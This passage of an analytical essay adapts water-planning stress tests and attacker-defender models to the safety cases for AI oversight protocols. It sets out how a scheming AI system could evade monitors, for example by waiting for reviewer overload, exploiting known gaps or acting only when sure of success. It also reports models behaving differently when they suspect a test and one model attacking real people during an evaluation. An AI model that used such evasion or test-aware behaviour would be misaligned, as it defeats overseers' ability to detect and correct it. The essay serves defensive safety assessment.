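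Another remedy is to widen the ranges. Udall and Fleck quote the water manager Pat Mulroy, who was let down by false probabilities and afterwards wanted to hear only about possibilities. But very wide ranges can also skew the results, since a factor can look more important simply because the analysts gave it a wider range, as the arithmetic above shows.

The people who depend on the system can also point out what is missing. *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* (2020), the main article on the 14-factor study, warns against grouping users too broadly, since two users in the same group may fail for different reasons. Reed adds that neighbouring farmers with similar rights can have different vulnerabilities. For an oversight protocol, the equivalent would be to ask the night-shift reviewers, as well as the head of the review team,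 what is missing.

Planners may also struggle to see how a failure develops when there are so many results. *Scenario Storyline Discovery for Planning in Multi‐Actor Human‐Natural Systems Confronting Change* sorts futures by their effects on different users, then picks out storylines, which describe how a drought unfolds and whom it affects. Planners can check a storyline against their own experience more easily than a cloud of points. The storylines come from runs of a model, so they can't include a factor that nobody put in it.

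The newest work addresses the assumption of independence more directly. *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems* (Hadjimichael, 2026) describes simulations of hundreds of thousands of scenarios for the Upper Colorado, which confirm that the main causes of shortage differ between users, and for the same user between mild and severe shortages. Hadjimichael is now adding artificial weather that uses copulas, functions that describe how variables move together separately from how each one varies. Analysts can then treat the relationship between temperature and rainfall as uncertain too and test several versions of it, though they still have to decide which relationships to vary.

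### The list behind the test

A stress test can thoroughly cover the space its analysts have defined, but they define it by listing what belongs in it, and that list is open to the same lapses as the car mechanics' fault tree and the hospital teams' lists.

A list of factors may still be easier to get right than a list of threats, since one factor, such as the number of flags per day, can stand for many causes. But leaving out one factor can hide every failure that depends on it, as leaving out transbasin demand would have done. Neither Quinn nor McPhail measured how complete analysts' lists of factors usually are. A developer could roughly estimate this for its own protocol by having two teams separately list the factors and their ranges, then applying the overlap estimate from the antibiotic study, before anyone runs the model.

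## Whether the argument survives an opponent who chooses

The main objection to borrowing decision scaling and robust decision making for AI oversight is that planners developed both methods for conditions that nobody chooses, such as rainfall. A misaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from its developers', might search for its overseers' weak point, so a gap in a stress test could be more dangerous in AI oversight than in reservoir planning.

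### Nature and a chooser

Call the failing region F. When conditions arise by chance, the chance of failure is the probability of that region:

chance of failure = Pr(F)

A chooser picks a condition. Let K be the conditions whose effects it knows, and R the conditions it can reach, either by causing them or by waiting for them. Then

chance of failure ≈ 1 if F, K and R share at least one condition, and ≈ 0 if they don't

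(It could still break the protocol by luck, so the second figure isn't exactly zero.)

In the example of a monitor and its reviewers, the protocol failed in 9 of 25 cases. If all 25 were equally likely, the chance of failure would be 36%, and fixing eight of the nine would reduce it to 4%. But the eight repairs achieve nothing against an opponent that knows about the ninth case and can reach it. If the opponent couldn't reach any of the nine, it wasn't much of a danger even before the repairs.

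Coverage and density matter less for the same reason. A box that contains 90% of a water plan's failures is a good summary of when the plan fails, but an opponent can choose a failure from the other 10%.

An opponent can sometimes defeat safeguards just by waiting. In the earlier example of three safeguards that all failed during surges in work, only about 2% of harmful actions got through, because the actions were spread evenly over time. An AI system that could recognise a surge and acted only then would get through every time. If each day had a 2% chance of a surge, it would wait 50 days on average. The opponent who kept to weakly monitored tasks also needed no new abilities or access, since it only had to choose among tasks it already did.

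The size of the failing region still matters if the opponent doesn't know where it is. Suppose a share p of possible attempts would succeed, the opponent picks among them blindly, and each failed attempt has a chance q of getting it stopped for good. The chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × q]

With p at 1% and q at 90%, this is about 1.1%, hardly more than the chance for a single random attempt. With q at 5% it rises to 17%, and with q at zero the opponent succeeds eventually. A protocol that reliably notices failed attempts, and stops the system after the first one, therefore makes a chooser behave a little more like the weather. (The formula assumes that the opponent learns nothing from its failures, which is generous to the developer.)

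### Why multiplying threat by vulnerability misleads

Terrorism-risk analysts had this argument years ago. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which adopted methods that engineers had first used for nuclear reactor accidents. One formula was

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The formula multiplies the three in any order, so it seems not to matter whether an assessment starts with threat or vulnerability.

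Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, lists several problems with the formula: its three inputs are subjective and ambiguous, it ignores correlations between them, the risks of different targets can't simply be added up, and the scores don't show how best to spend a defence budget.

Multiplying threat by average vulnerability can rank sites wrongly when the two are correlated. Suppose a guard is away from one site on half of all days, an attack works only when the guard is away, and attackers know this and strike on exactly those days. The threat and the average vulnerability are both 0.5, so the formula gives a 0.25 chance of a successful attack each day, but the real chance is 0.5. At a second site, the threat and the vulnerability are both 0.6 and unrelated, so the chance is 0.36. The formula therefore wrongly ranks the second site as more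 endangered. An analyst could correct this by defining vulnerability as the chance of success on days when attackers strike, but would then need to know how attackers choose their days.

Publishing a risk ranking can also change the risks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacks the experts called most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead copy whatever the experts thought most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would have been just as accurate. An AI system that reads a published safety case could respond in either way.

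Past records can mislead too. In another of their invented examples, a defender counts successful attacks of two types.

| Attackers | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens the defences against type A. But type B is easier for both groups, and looks harder only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If the new defences push everyone towards type B, the success rate roughly doubles within each group. A developer could make the same mistake with logs that mix attempts by weaker and stronger AI models.

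Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell's second point still has some force because a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* also concluded that probabilistic event trees alone were insufficient for assessing bioterrorism.

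### Dividing a budget between two targets

A defence that works best against chance events can work poorly against an opponent who chooses where to attack. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how best to divide a limited budget among sites under each kind of threat. The defender should concentrate the money where it does the most good when the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the opponent is strategic. Dividing the budget proportionally, which is common practice, is not optimal in either case.

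Suppose an AI system handles a company's payments and customer records. The worst incident would cost £9 million in payments and £6 million in records. The company has five reviewers, and each one assigned to an area reduces the cost of an incident there by £1 million. Three-quarters of accidental incidents involve the records. The table gives the cost per incident, first for accidents and then for an opponent who picks the more expensive area.

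| Reviewers on payments and records | Average accident | Chosen incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 5 | £3.0 million | £9 million |
| 3 and 2 (proportional to cost) | £4.5 million | £6 million |
| 4 and 1 | £5.0 million | £5 million |

In the last row, an incident costs £5 million in either area, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing between them. However, accidents cost more on average than under the first allocation. If a share s of incidents is deliberate, the average incident costs £(3 + 6s) million under the first allocation and £5 million under the last, so the last is cheaper when more than a third of incidents are deliberate. A safety case for an oversight protocol has to hold even if the AI system misbehaves, which effectively sets s at 1.

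The answer also depends on what the opponent can find out. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker's plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths for three kinds of attacker. The first two want only to succeed. The third, added here to extend the example, wants to cause the most deaths and can see the defences.

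| Defence | Can't investigate further | Can learn beforehand whether B will work | Sees the defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 600,000 |
| Heavy on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Light on both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 120,000 |

If the attacker can't investigate, the defender should concentrate its defences on B. If it can investigate, there is a 40% chance that it discovers B won't work and tries A instead, so splitting the defences is better. The advantage of splitting is larger against an attacker who sees the defences and switches to A.

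An attacker that can investigate both plans has a 72% chance of success, the same as when it can investigate only B, and higher than the 60% when it can't investigate at all. Brown and Cox suggest that the defender is safest when the attacker can investigate both, because there is then a 28% chance that it finds neither will work and doesn't attack. That seems wrong, because the attacker gives up only attacks that would have failed. Overseers learn a lot from failed attempts, so losing them makes oversight harder. If a log shows no attacks, the AI system might be well behaved, or it might act only when it is sure of success.

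### Starting from the worst damage

If nobody can estimate an attacker's intentions, analysts can ask how much damage an attack could do to the system. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) does this by applying attacker-defender models to oil pipelines, borders and power grids. (This is the Gerald Brown of Brown and Cox, not the Brown who helped develop decision scaling.)

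The fullest version has three stages. The defender protects some parts of the system, the attacker sees this and destroys others, and the operator runs what is left as cheaply as possible:

min over defences, max over attacks, min over ways of operating, of the cost

Solving the model gives the defence whose worst case is least bad. Analysts don't have to specify who the attacker is, what it wants or how likely it is to strike. They specify only a limit on its resources, such as the number of places it can hit at once, and can try several limits if they don't know the real one. The models assume that the attacker understands the system perfectly. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues call this assumption strong but prudent, since the defender does no worse if the attacker knows less.

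They tested the three-stage model on a standard grid with 69 power lines, in which the attacker can cut four lines and the defender can protect eight. With no defences, the worst attack costs about $915,000 an hour in unmet demand. The best defence reduces this to about $421,000 and protects only two of the four lines cut in that attack. The more obvious defence, which protects all four and chooses the other four as well as possible, only reduces the cost to about $538,000 because the attacker cuts four different lines.

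An AI developer should compare whole sets of safeguards by the worst attack that remains possible under each. The more obvious response is to fix whatever the red team found and spend the rest of the budget elsewhere, which is still better than doing nothing.

Analysts can also use the models to find defences that don't depend on the attacker's strength. For part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana, they found that destroying the two storage sites would stop all output. If a central "backbone" was protected, an attacker had to destroy at least seven other components to halve output. With a ten-mile security zone around each storage site, three-quarters of the capacity survived any number of attacks. A safety case could use a result like the last one without estimating what the adversary can do, but it would still need to show that the zones hold.

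In a study of the border near Yuma, Arizona, the chance of detection depended heavily on whether people crossing illegally knew about the security measures. With no improvements, a person taking the best route had a 4% chance of being detected. Adding visible checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter raised this to between 7% and 11%. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%, though the analysts warn that people would eventually learn about them. Hiding how a monitor works could likewise shrink K for a while, but a safety case that depends on secrecy needs a date by which someone checks whether the monitor's workings are still secret.

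Attacker-defender models need a good model of the system. Grid operators have one, and may run something like it thousands of times a day. Even so, in 2006 the three-stage attacker-defender model was too hard to solve for a full-sized grid. In *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (2011), Alderson, Brown and colleagues worked through a realistic version for a transport network.

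The assumption of a perfect attacker can also be too pessimistic. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, notes that most models of terrorists' judgments assume full rationality, and looks for more realistic models. For oversight, though, underestimating the opponent is probably the worse mistake, because developers expect AI systems to become more capable.

### Planning without a named enemy

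Military planners had a public version of this dispute. In the 1990s, the US Department of Defense planned mainly around two possible wars, one that North Korea would start against the South and one that Iraq would start in the Gulf. According to GAO, the auditing body of the US Congress, a review the department submitted on 30 September 2001 moved planning from this "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one. The *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* explains that nobody could know who would threaten the United States decades later, but planners could anticipate what abilities an adversary might use. They would therefore focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who it was or where the war would be.

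USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) calls the result of capability-based planning a costly disaster. It argues that an unnamed enemy has no geography, allies, aims or preferred way of fighting, so planners can't tell which weapons would be useful. A short-range stealth fighter made sense in Europe in 1990, where airfields were plentiful. In the Pacific, where bases are few and far apart, range and payload matter much more than stealth. The usefulness of an AI safeguard can also depend on the threat. Strict limits on internet access help a great deal against an AI system that needs outside computers, but not at all against one that puts flaws in the code it was asked to write.

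*Bad Idea* (2017), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the dispute is largely false. Capabilities-based planners still assess threats, and differ mainly in considering a wider range of them. The two old scenarios give little reason to trust a narrow range, since the United States invaded Iraq and North Korea had not invaded the South.

The Pentagon returned to planning mostly for specific, current dangers under Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, according to *Threats or Capabilities?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO reports that the Pentagon later updated its planning scenarios to match the threats named in the 2018 National Defense Strategy. *The Next National Defense Strategy* proposes planning around missions instead.

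The 2001 reform stopped specifying who the enemy was but still specified what it could do, so it was never purely vulnerability-first. Similarly, the only thing an attacker-defender model specifies about the attacker is a resource limit.

### Capability-based planning for AI crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They use "capabilities" to mean what the defender can do, such as shutting down a deployed AI system, whereas the 2001 review also meant what the enemy could do. They argue that preparing for the most likely crisis is a poor strategy. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

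Their method assesses 65 capabilities against a library of scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. Within each class, the researchers vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, which gives eight combinations. They do this because hand-picked sets can be lopsided. For example, 12 of 15 US national planning scenarios involved terrorism. Raters then judge whether each capability would be relevant, whether a government could use it in time without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be, and what harm it might do to others.

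The team has rated only 13 capabilities so far, each at most twice, so the results are illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When the team counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system rose to 32%.

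Most of these scores are shares of scenarios, which is a sensible measure if no one chooses which crises occur. But if an opponent can bring about one particular scenario out of 28, a capability that matters only there could matter more than one that helps in 20. The rule for finding capabilities with no substitute comes closer to what a defender needs. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so an opponent would have to find only one that was missing.

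### Which starting point a chooser favours

A supporter of vulnerability-first assessment can argue that an opponent who chooses where to attack makes every unlisted weakness dangerous. A flaw that would arise by accident once in a century might be the first one an opponent uses. The terrorism analysts add that forecasts of an opponent's behaviour can be worse than useless, and the power-grid study shows that protecting against the best-known attack wastes part of the budget. These points support examining the system before guessing at an opponent's intentions.

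Proponents of threat-first assessment reply that nearly everything has a breaking condition if the opponent is powerful enough. Without some limit on K and R, no protocol would pass, and the developer would learn only that an all-powerful AI system could defeat it. Attacker-defender models also have such a limit. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues suggest that an analyst might assume terrorists can't strike more than ten substations in a region at once. That number is a small threat model, and the results depend on it. For an AI system, the limit has to come from evidence about its abilities, which is harder to collect if the system suspects it is being tested.

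The threat-first reply seems right about the limit, but it doesn't justify starting from a list of strategies. A limit on access, such as "the AI system can't change its own logs", rules out many strategies, including ones nobody has imagined, and a developer can check it by inspecting permissions. A limit on skill, such as "it can't write code that would fool a reviewer", is much harder to check and may stop being true with the next model. A safety case should therefore rely on the protocol's access restrictions where possible, and on the system's lack of skill only when there is no alternative.

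Decision scaling transfers less well than robust decision making to a setting with an opponent. Its last step uses projections to judge how likely the failing conditions are, which makes sense only for conditions that nobody chooses. A developer can keep that step for accidents and growing workloads, but for an opponent it has to work out what the opponent could know and reach.

Random sampling can estimate how much of the space fails, but it easily misses small failing regions, and an opponent who can choose needs only one. Assessors should therefore use part of their computing time to search deliberately for the worst reachable case, as the power-grid analysts did, and search again after each repair.

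## Whether AI oversight can be modelled and its risks weighed

To search for the worst reachable case, assessors need a model of the protocol. AI assessors have much less to work with than water planners, who have models of rivers and reservoirs that they have checked against long records, a standard for acceptable performance, and a collection of climate projections for weighing the failures they find.

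### Checking the simulator

A hydrologist who models a river often has decades of rainfall and flow measurements. They adjust the model until it reproduces part of the record, then run it on the rainfall of other years and compare its flows with what the gauges measured. A common score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

score = 1 − Σ(measured flow − modelled flow)² ÷ Σ(measured flow − average flow)²

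A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. A high score doesn't guarantee that the model will work in a much hotter climate, but it's a good reason to trust the model slightly beyond the record.

The closest equivalent in AI is an evaluation run, in which developers give an AI system a task in an artificial setting and record what it does. To check these runs as a hydrologist would, developers have to compare the results with behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this for six models at OpenAI. They looked at long tasks in which an AI agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations.

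That is surprising, since a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that sentence, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work very tentative. The result may be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added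 sentence also hints at what the test is measuring.

Errors in evaluation runs seem to go in both directions and to differ in size between two versions of the same AI model. They therefore can't be corrected by a fixed percentage, as a hydrologist could do with a model that always overestimates flow by 10%.

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026; also reported by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). This weakens the results of both threat-first and vulnerability-first assessments. A threat-first assessor uses evaluation runs to show that the system can't carry out a strategy, or that the monitor would catch it. A vulnerability-first assessor uses them to estimate d, the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. If the system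 acts differently when it suspects a test, the runs don't show either assessor how it would act in deployment.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate audit in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness makes the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

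AI systems also change faster than rivers, so a correct value of d may become wrong within months. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

Even perfectly realistic evaluations could not easily establish a very low failure rate. If n independent runs produce no failures, assessors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. Showing that it was below one in ten million would take about 30 million such runs.

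### The missing threshold

The 95% reliability standard in the Boston example was arbitrary, but planners can at least check whether a reservoir meets it. Over fifty years, or 600 months, the standard allows 30 months of shortages, which is enough to count.

There is no agreed limit on harm for AI oversight, and the suggested limits cover different harms and periods. Buhl and colleagues used a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least a thousand people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested 0.25% for the total risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster over an AI company's lifetime, and has some sympathy for 1%.

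A limit on harm also has to become a limit on the protocol's performance. Suppose the AI system makes a harmful attempts per year, the protocol catches a share c of them, and each one it misses has a probability h of causing the disaster. Then, as long as the result is small,

chance of disaster per year ≈ a × (1 − c) × h

With the limit of one in ten million and an h of one in a thousand (a made-up figure), the protocol has to catch 99% of attempts if the system makes one per century, and 99.999% if it makes ten a year. So even people who agreed on the acceptable harm could disagree about the threshold, because they would disagree about how often the system misbehaves.

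OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared standards. The company wants limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. It suggests a series of capability thresholds at which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to tell when a model has reached a threshold.

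*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal gives neither the first cutoff nor the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check. Perplexity could help with the cutoff, since it might show that a model is due for a check. It would not provide the missing evidence, because it does not measure whether reviewers can follow what the model does.

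Formal standards may take a while. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform such standards, but AISI doesn't intend to impose requirements itself. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and incident reporting. Pooled incident reports might eventually help assessors roughly estimate *a*, at least for attempts that somebody noticed.

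### No projections to count

Decision scaling weights the failing region by the share of climate projections that fall in it. This measure is crude, but the projections come from models built on tested physics and all describe the future in the same units. Describing one projection in more detail doesn't change that share.

The share of threat models that lead to failure depends on how finely the models are divided. Suppose four out of ten threat models lead to failure. If someone splits one of those four into five variants, eight out of 14 now lead to failure, and the share rises from 40% to 57% without any change in the danger.

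Experts could estimate the probabilities directly, though Greenblatt expects estimates of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, to depend heavily on each expert's prior beliefs. Suppose one expert starts at 50% and another at 5%, and both agree that some evidence is five times as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. By Bayes' theorem, the first ends up at about 17% and the second at about 1%, so their estimates still differ by a factor of about 16 even though they agree about the evidence.

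This problem applies only to the AI system's intentions. A company can forecast its workload and staffing in the ordinary way, and can weigh the risk of failures in these areas much as planners weigh the risk of drought.

### Good enough in most futures

Robust satisficing is a rule for choosing without agreed probabilities. It favours a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether the rule is rational, focusing on its use in RDM.

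RDM's developers accept that people should seek the best expected result when they know the risks well. Under deep uncertainty, they distrust choices that depend on a single set of probabilities, because another equally defensible set might favour a different plan. Mogensen and Thorstad also consider a motivation from voting theory, in which each future counts as one vote for every plan that is good enough in that future, and the plan with the most votes wins.

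But counting approvals may bring the probabilities back in. With n futures,

share of futures in which a plan passes = Σ (1/n) × (1 if it passes, 0 if it fails)

This is the plan's expected value if all the futures are equally likely and only passing matters. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed a similar rule in 1972, noted the equivalence. A planner who counts the futures but refuses to say how likely they are is in effect treating them as equally likely.

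One way round this is to require a plan's expected performance to be acceptable under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. Suppose a protocol catches 90% of harmful actions on ordinary days and 60% during surges in work, and experts think surges happen on anywhere from 1% to 20% of days. If harmful actions are spread evenly over time, the average is between 84% and 89.7%. It stays above a threshold of 80% throughout, so the experts don't need to settle their disagreement. (An opponent who waits for a surge faces the 60% whatever the experts think.)

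Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough". Martin Starr's domain criterion, which Lempert cites as an inspiration, chooses the plan that is *best* under the largest number of possible probability assignments. It is robust without satisficing, so wanting robustness isn't enough to justify satisficing. If two protocols pass in every future but one misses half as many harmful actions, a rule that treats them as equal seems to leave out something important. Satisficing also needs a threshold for "good enough". RAND's definition of a robust strategy requires "small regret", but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small, so the definition can't provide the threshold that AI oversight lacks.

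Supporters of robust satisficing could answer that it is only a rule of thumb and that it works in practice. Lempert and colleagues agree that somebody has to test whether it does. Mogensen and Thorstad thought in 2020 that the methods were too new to have a suitable track record.

### Whether companies will make the argument

Greenblatt doubts that companies will meet a strict standard even if someone sets one. In early 2025 he put the chance that they would make high-assurance safety cases at under 20%, assuming that within four years they build and use AI that outperforms the best human experts. Such a safety case would have to show that the world's most capable states couldn't steal the model, which he considers very difficult in that time. It would also have to address scheming. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which he thinks unlikely, he could imagine still putting the probability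 of scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would take a twelvefold reduction. He sees perhaps a 40% chance that safeguards designed to work even against a scheming system can't achieve even a tenfold reduction without burdening the company more than it could bear.

He also doesn't expect a company to stop because it can't make the case. The pause might have to last many years, and its competitors would carry on. He thinks a company more responsible than its rivals may do more good by continuing to compete. He therefore prefers tests that could produce clear evidence of danger or help developers choose between safeguards over tests whose bad results nobody would act on. A search for breaking conditions fits that preference fairly well.

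*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI has since paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the company says this hurt its competitive position. The pause is some evidence against the view that companies never stop, but little evidence about whether one would stop for years.

A company can also produce a safety case that the decision makers don't understand, particularly if they are in a hurry and an AI system wrote much of it. In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that auditors should be able to assess this understanding. Decision makers would have to show that they understand the decision, how it was framed, the system in its setting, and the argument for safety. For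 each, they would be tested on whether they can explain it, reason with it, and use it to make predictions, as well as challenge and revise it. They would also record what they don't understand and whether that matters.

The method allows rough models. It uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is untrue but true enough for the purpose. Assessors list the simplifications in their argument and justify each one for the decision at hand.

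Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Among other things, they had to deal with the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and with harmful code in robots that have already shipped. They found that looking for gaps in understanding changed the system's design as well as the paperwork. They haven't yet given the tests of understanding to real decision makers, so nobody knows whether the tests distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who have only rehearsed it.

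### What a rough model can find

Despite these doubts, a model that is too poor to predict how often a protocol will fail can still show what would make it fail. In the earlier example, 1,000 flags arrive on a normal day and the reviewers can check 1,200. Suppose there are 12 reviewers, each able to read 100 flags. The protocol catches 90% of harmful actions if they read every flag, and it must catch at least 80%. With nine reviewers it catches 81%, and with eight it catches 72%, so it fails when a fourth reviewer is absent.

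The 90% came from evaluation runs, so it may be wrong. The company still needs nine reviewers if the true figure is 95%, and ten if it is 85%. An error of this size matters much less to the staffing rota than to a claim about the probability of disaster. But if the true figure is 75%, the protocol fails with any number of reviewers, and the company won't discover this by working on the rota.

A stress test could vary several things today without a good model of the AI system:

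- the number of actions per day, including sudden surges
- the number of reviewers, and how fast they read at the end of a shift
- the monitor's false alarm rate
- failures that affect several safeguards at once, such as an outage of the activity log or a fault in an AI model that two monitors share

For these, a company can, like the hydrologist, fit the model to January's logs, run it on February's workload and compare the predicted backlog with the real one. It can also switch off the log in a copy of the protocol and see which safeguards stop working.

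Evaluation runs of the AI system are still useful for the rest, if assessors interpret them carefully. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is artificial. Because OpenAI found that models did worse in evaluations, such behaviour is better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it will happen.

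### Acting before anyone knows the odds

Once a company knows that its protocol fails when the log goes down, it can redesign the protocol so that the AI system stops work whenever that happens. The company can make this change without knowing how often logs fail, as long as it knows that the fix is inexpensive and doesn't create a worse problem. Much the same reasoning applies to replacing one of two monitors that share an AI model.

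An organisation that can't remove a breaking condition can limit how it uses the system, for instance by withholding any type of task on which it hasn't yet measured the monitor's performance. It can also reduce the system's daily allowance of actions when reviewers are away, so that the remaining reviewers can still read the same share of flags.

Each warning sign needs a threshold and a response, both written down in advance. In the staffing example, the company might call in a substitute if the number of reviewers drops to ten and halt the work if it drops to eight. Greenblatt's worry applies here, because a warning sign is useless if the people who see it have already decided to carry on.

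When a remedy costs a significant amount, people can still ask how likely a failure would have to be to justify it. If an extra reviewer costs £60,000 a year and would prevent an incident costing £6 million, the company should hire one if the annual chance of that incident is above 1%. Experts whose estimates range from 2% to 20% can therefore agree on hiring the reviewer, even though they disagree about the probability. For a much more expensive remedy, such as stopping a training run for a year, the break-even probability may fall within the range of their estimates, and then somebody has to decide without their agreement.
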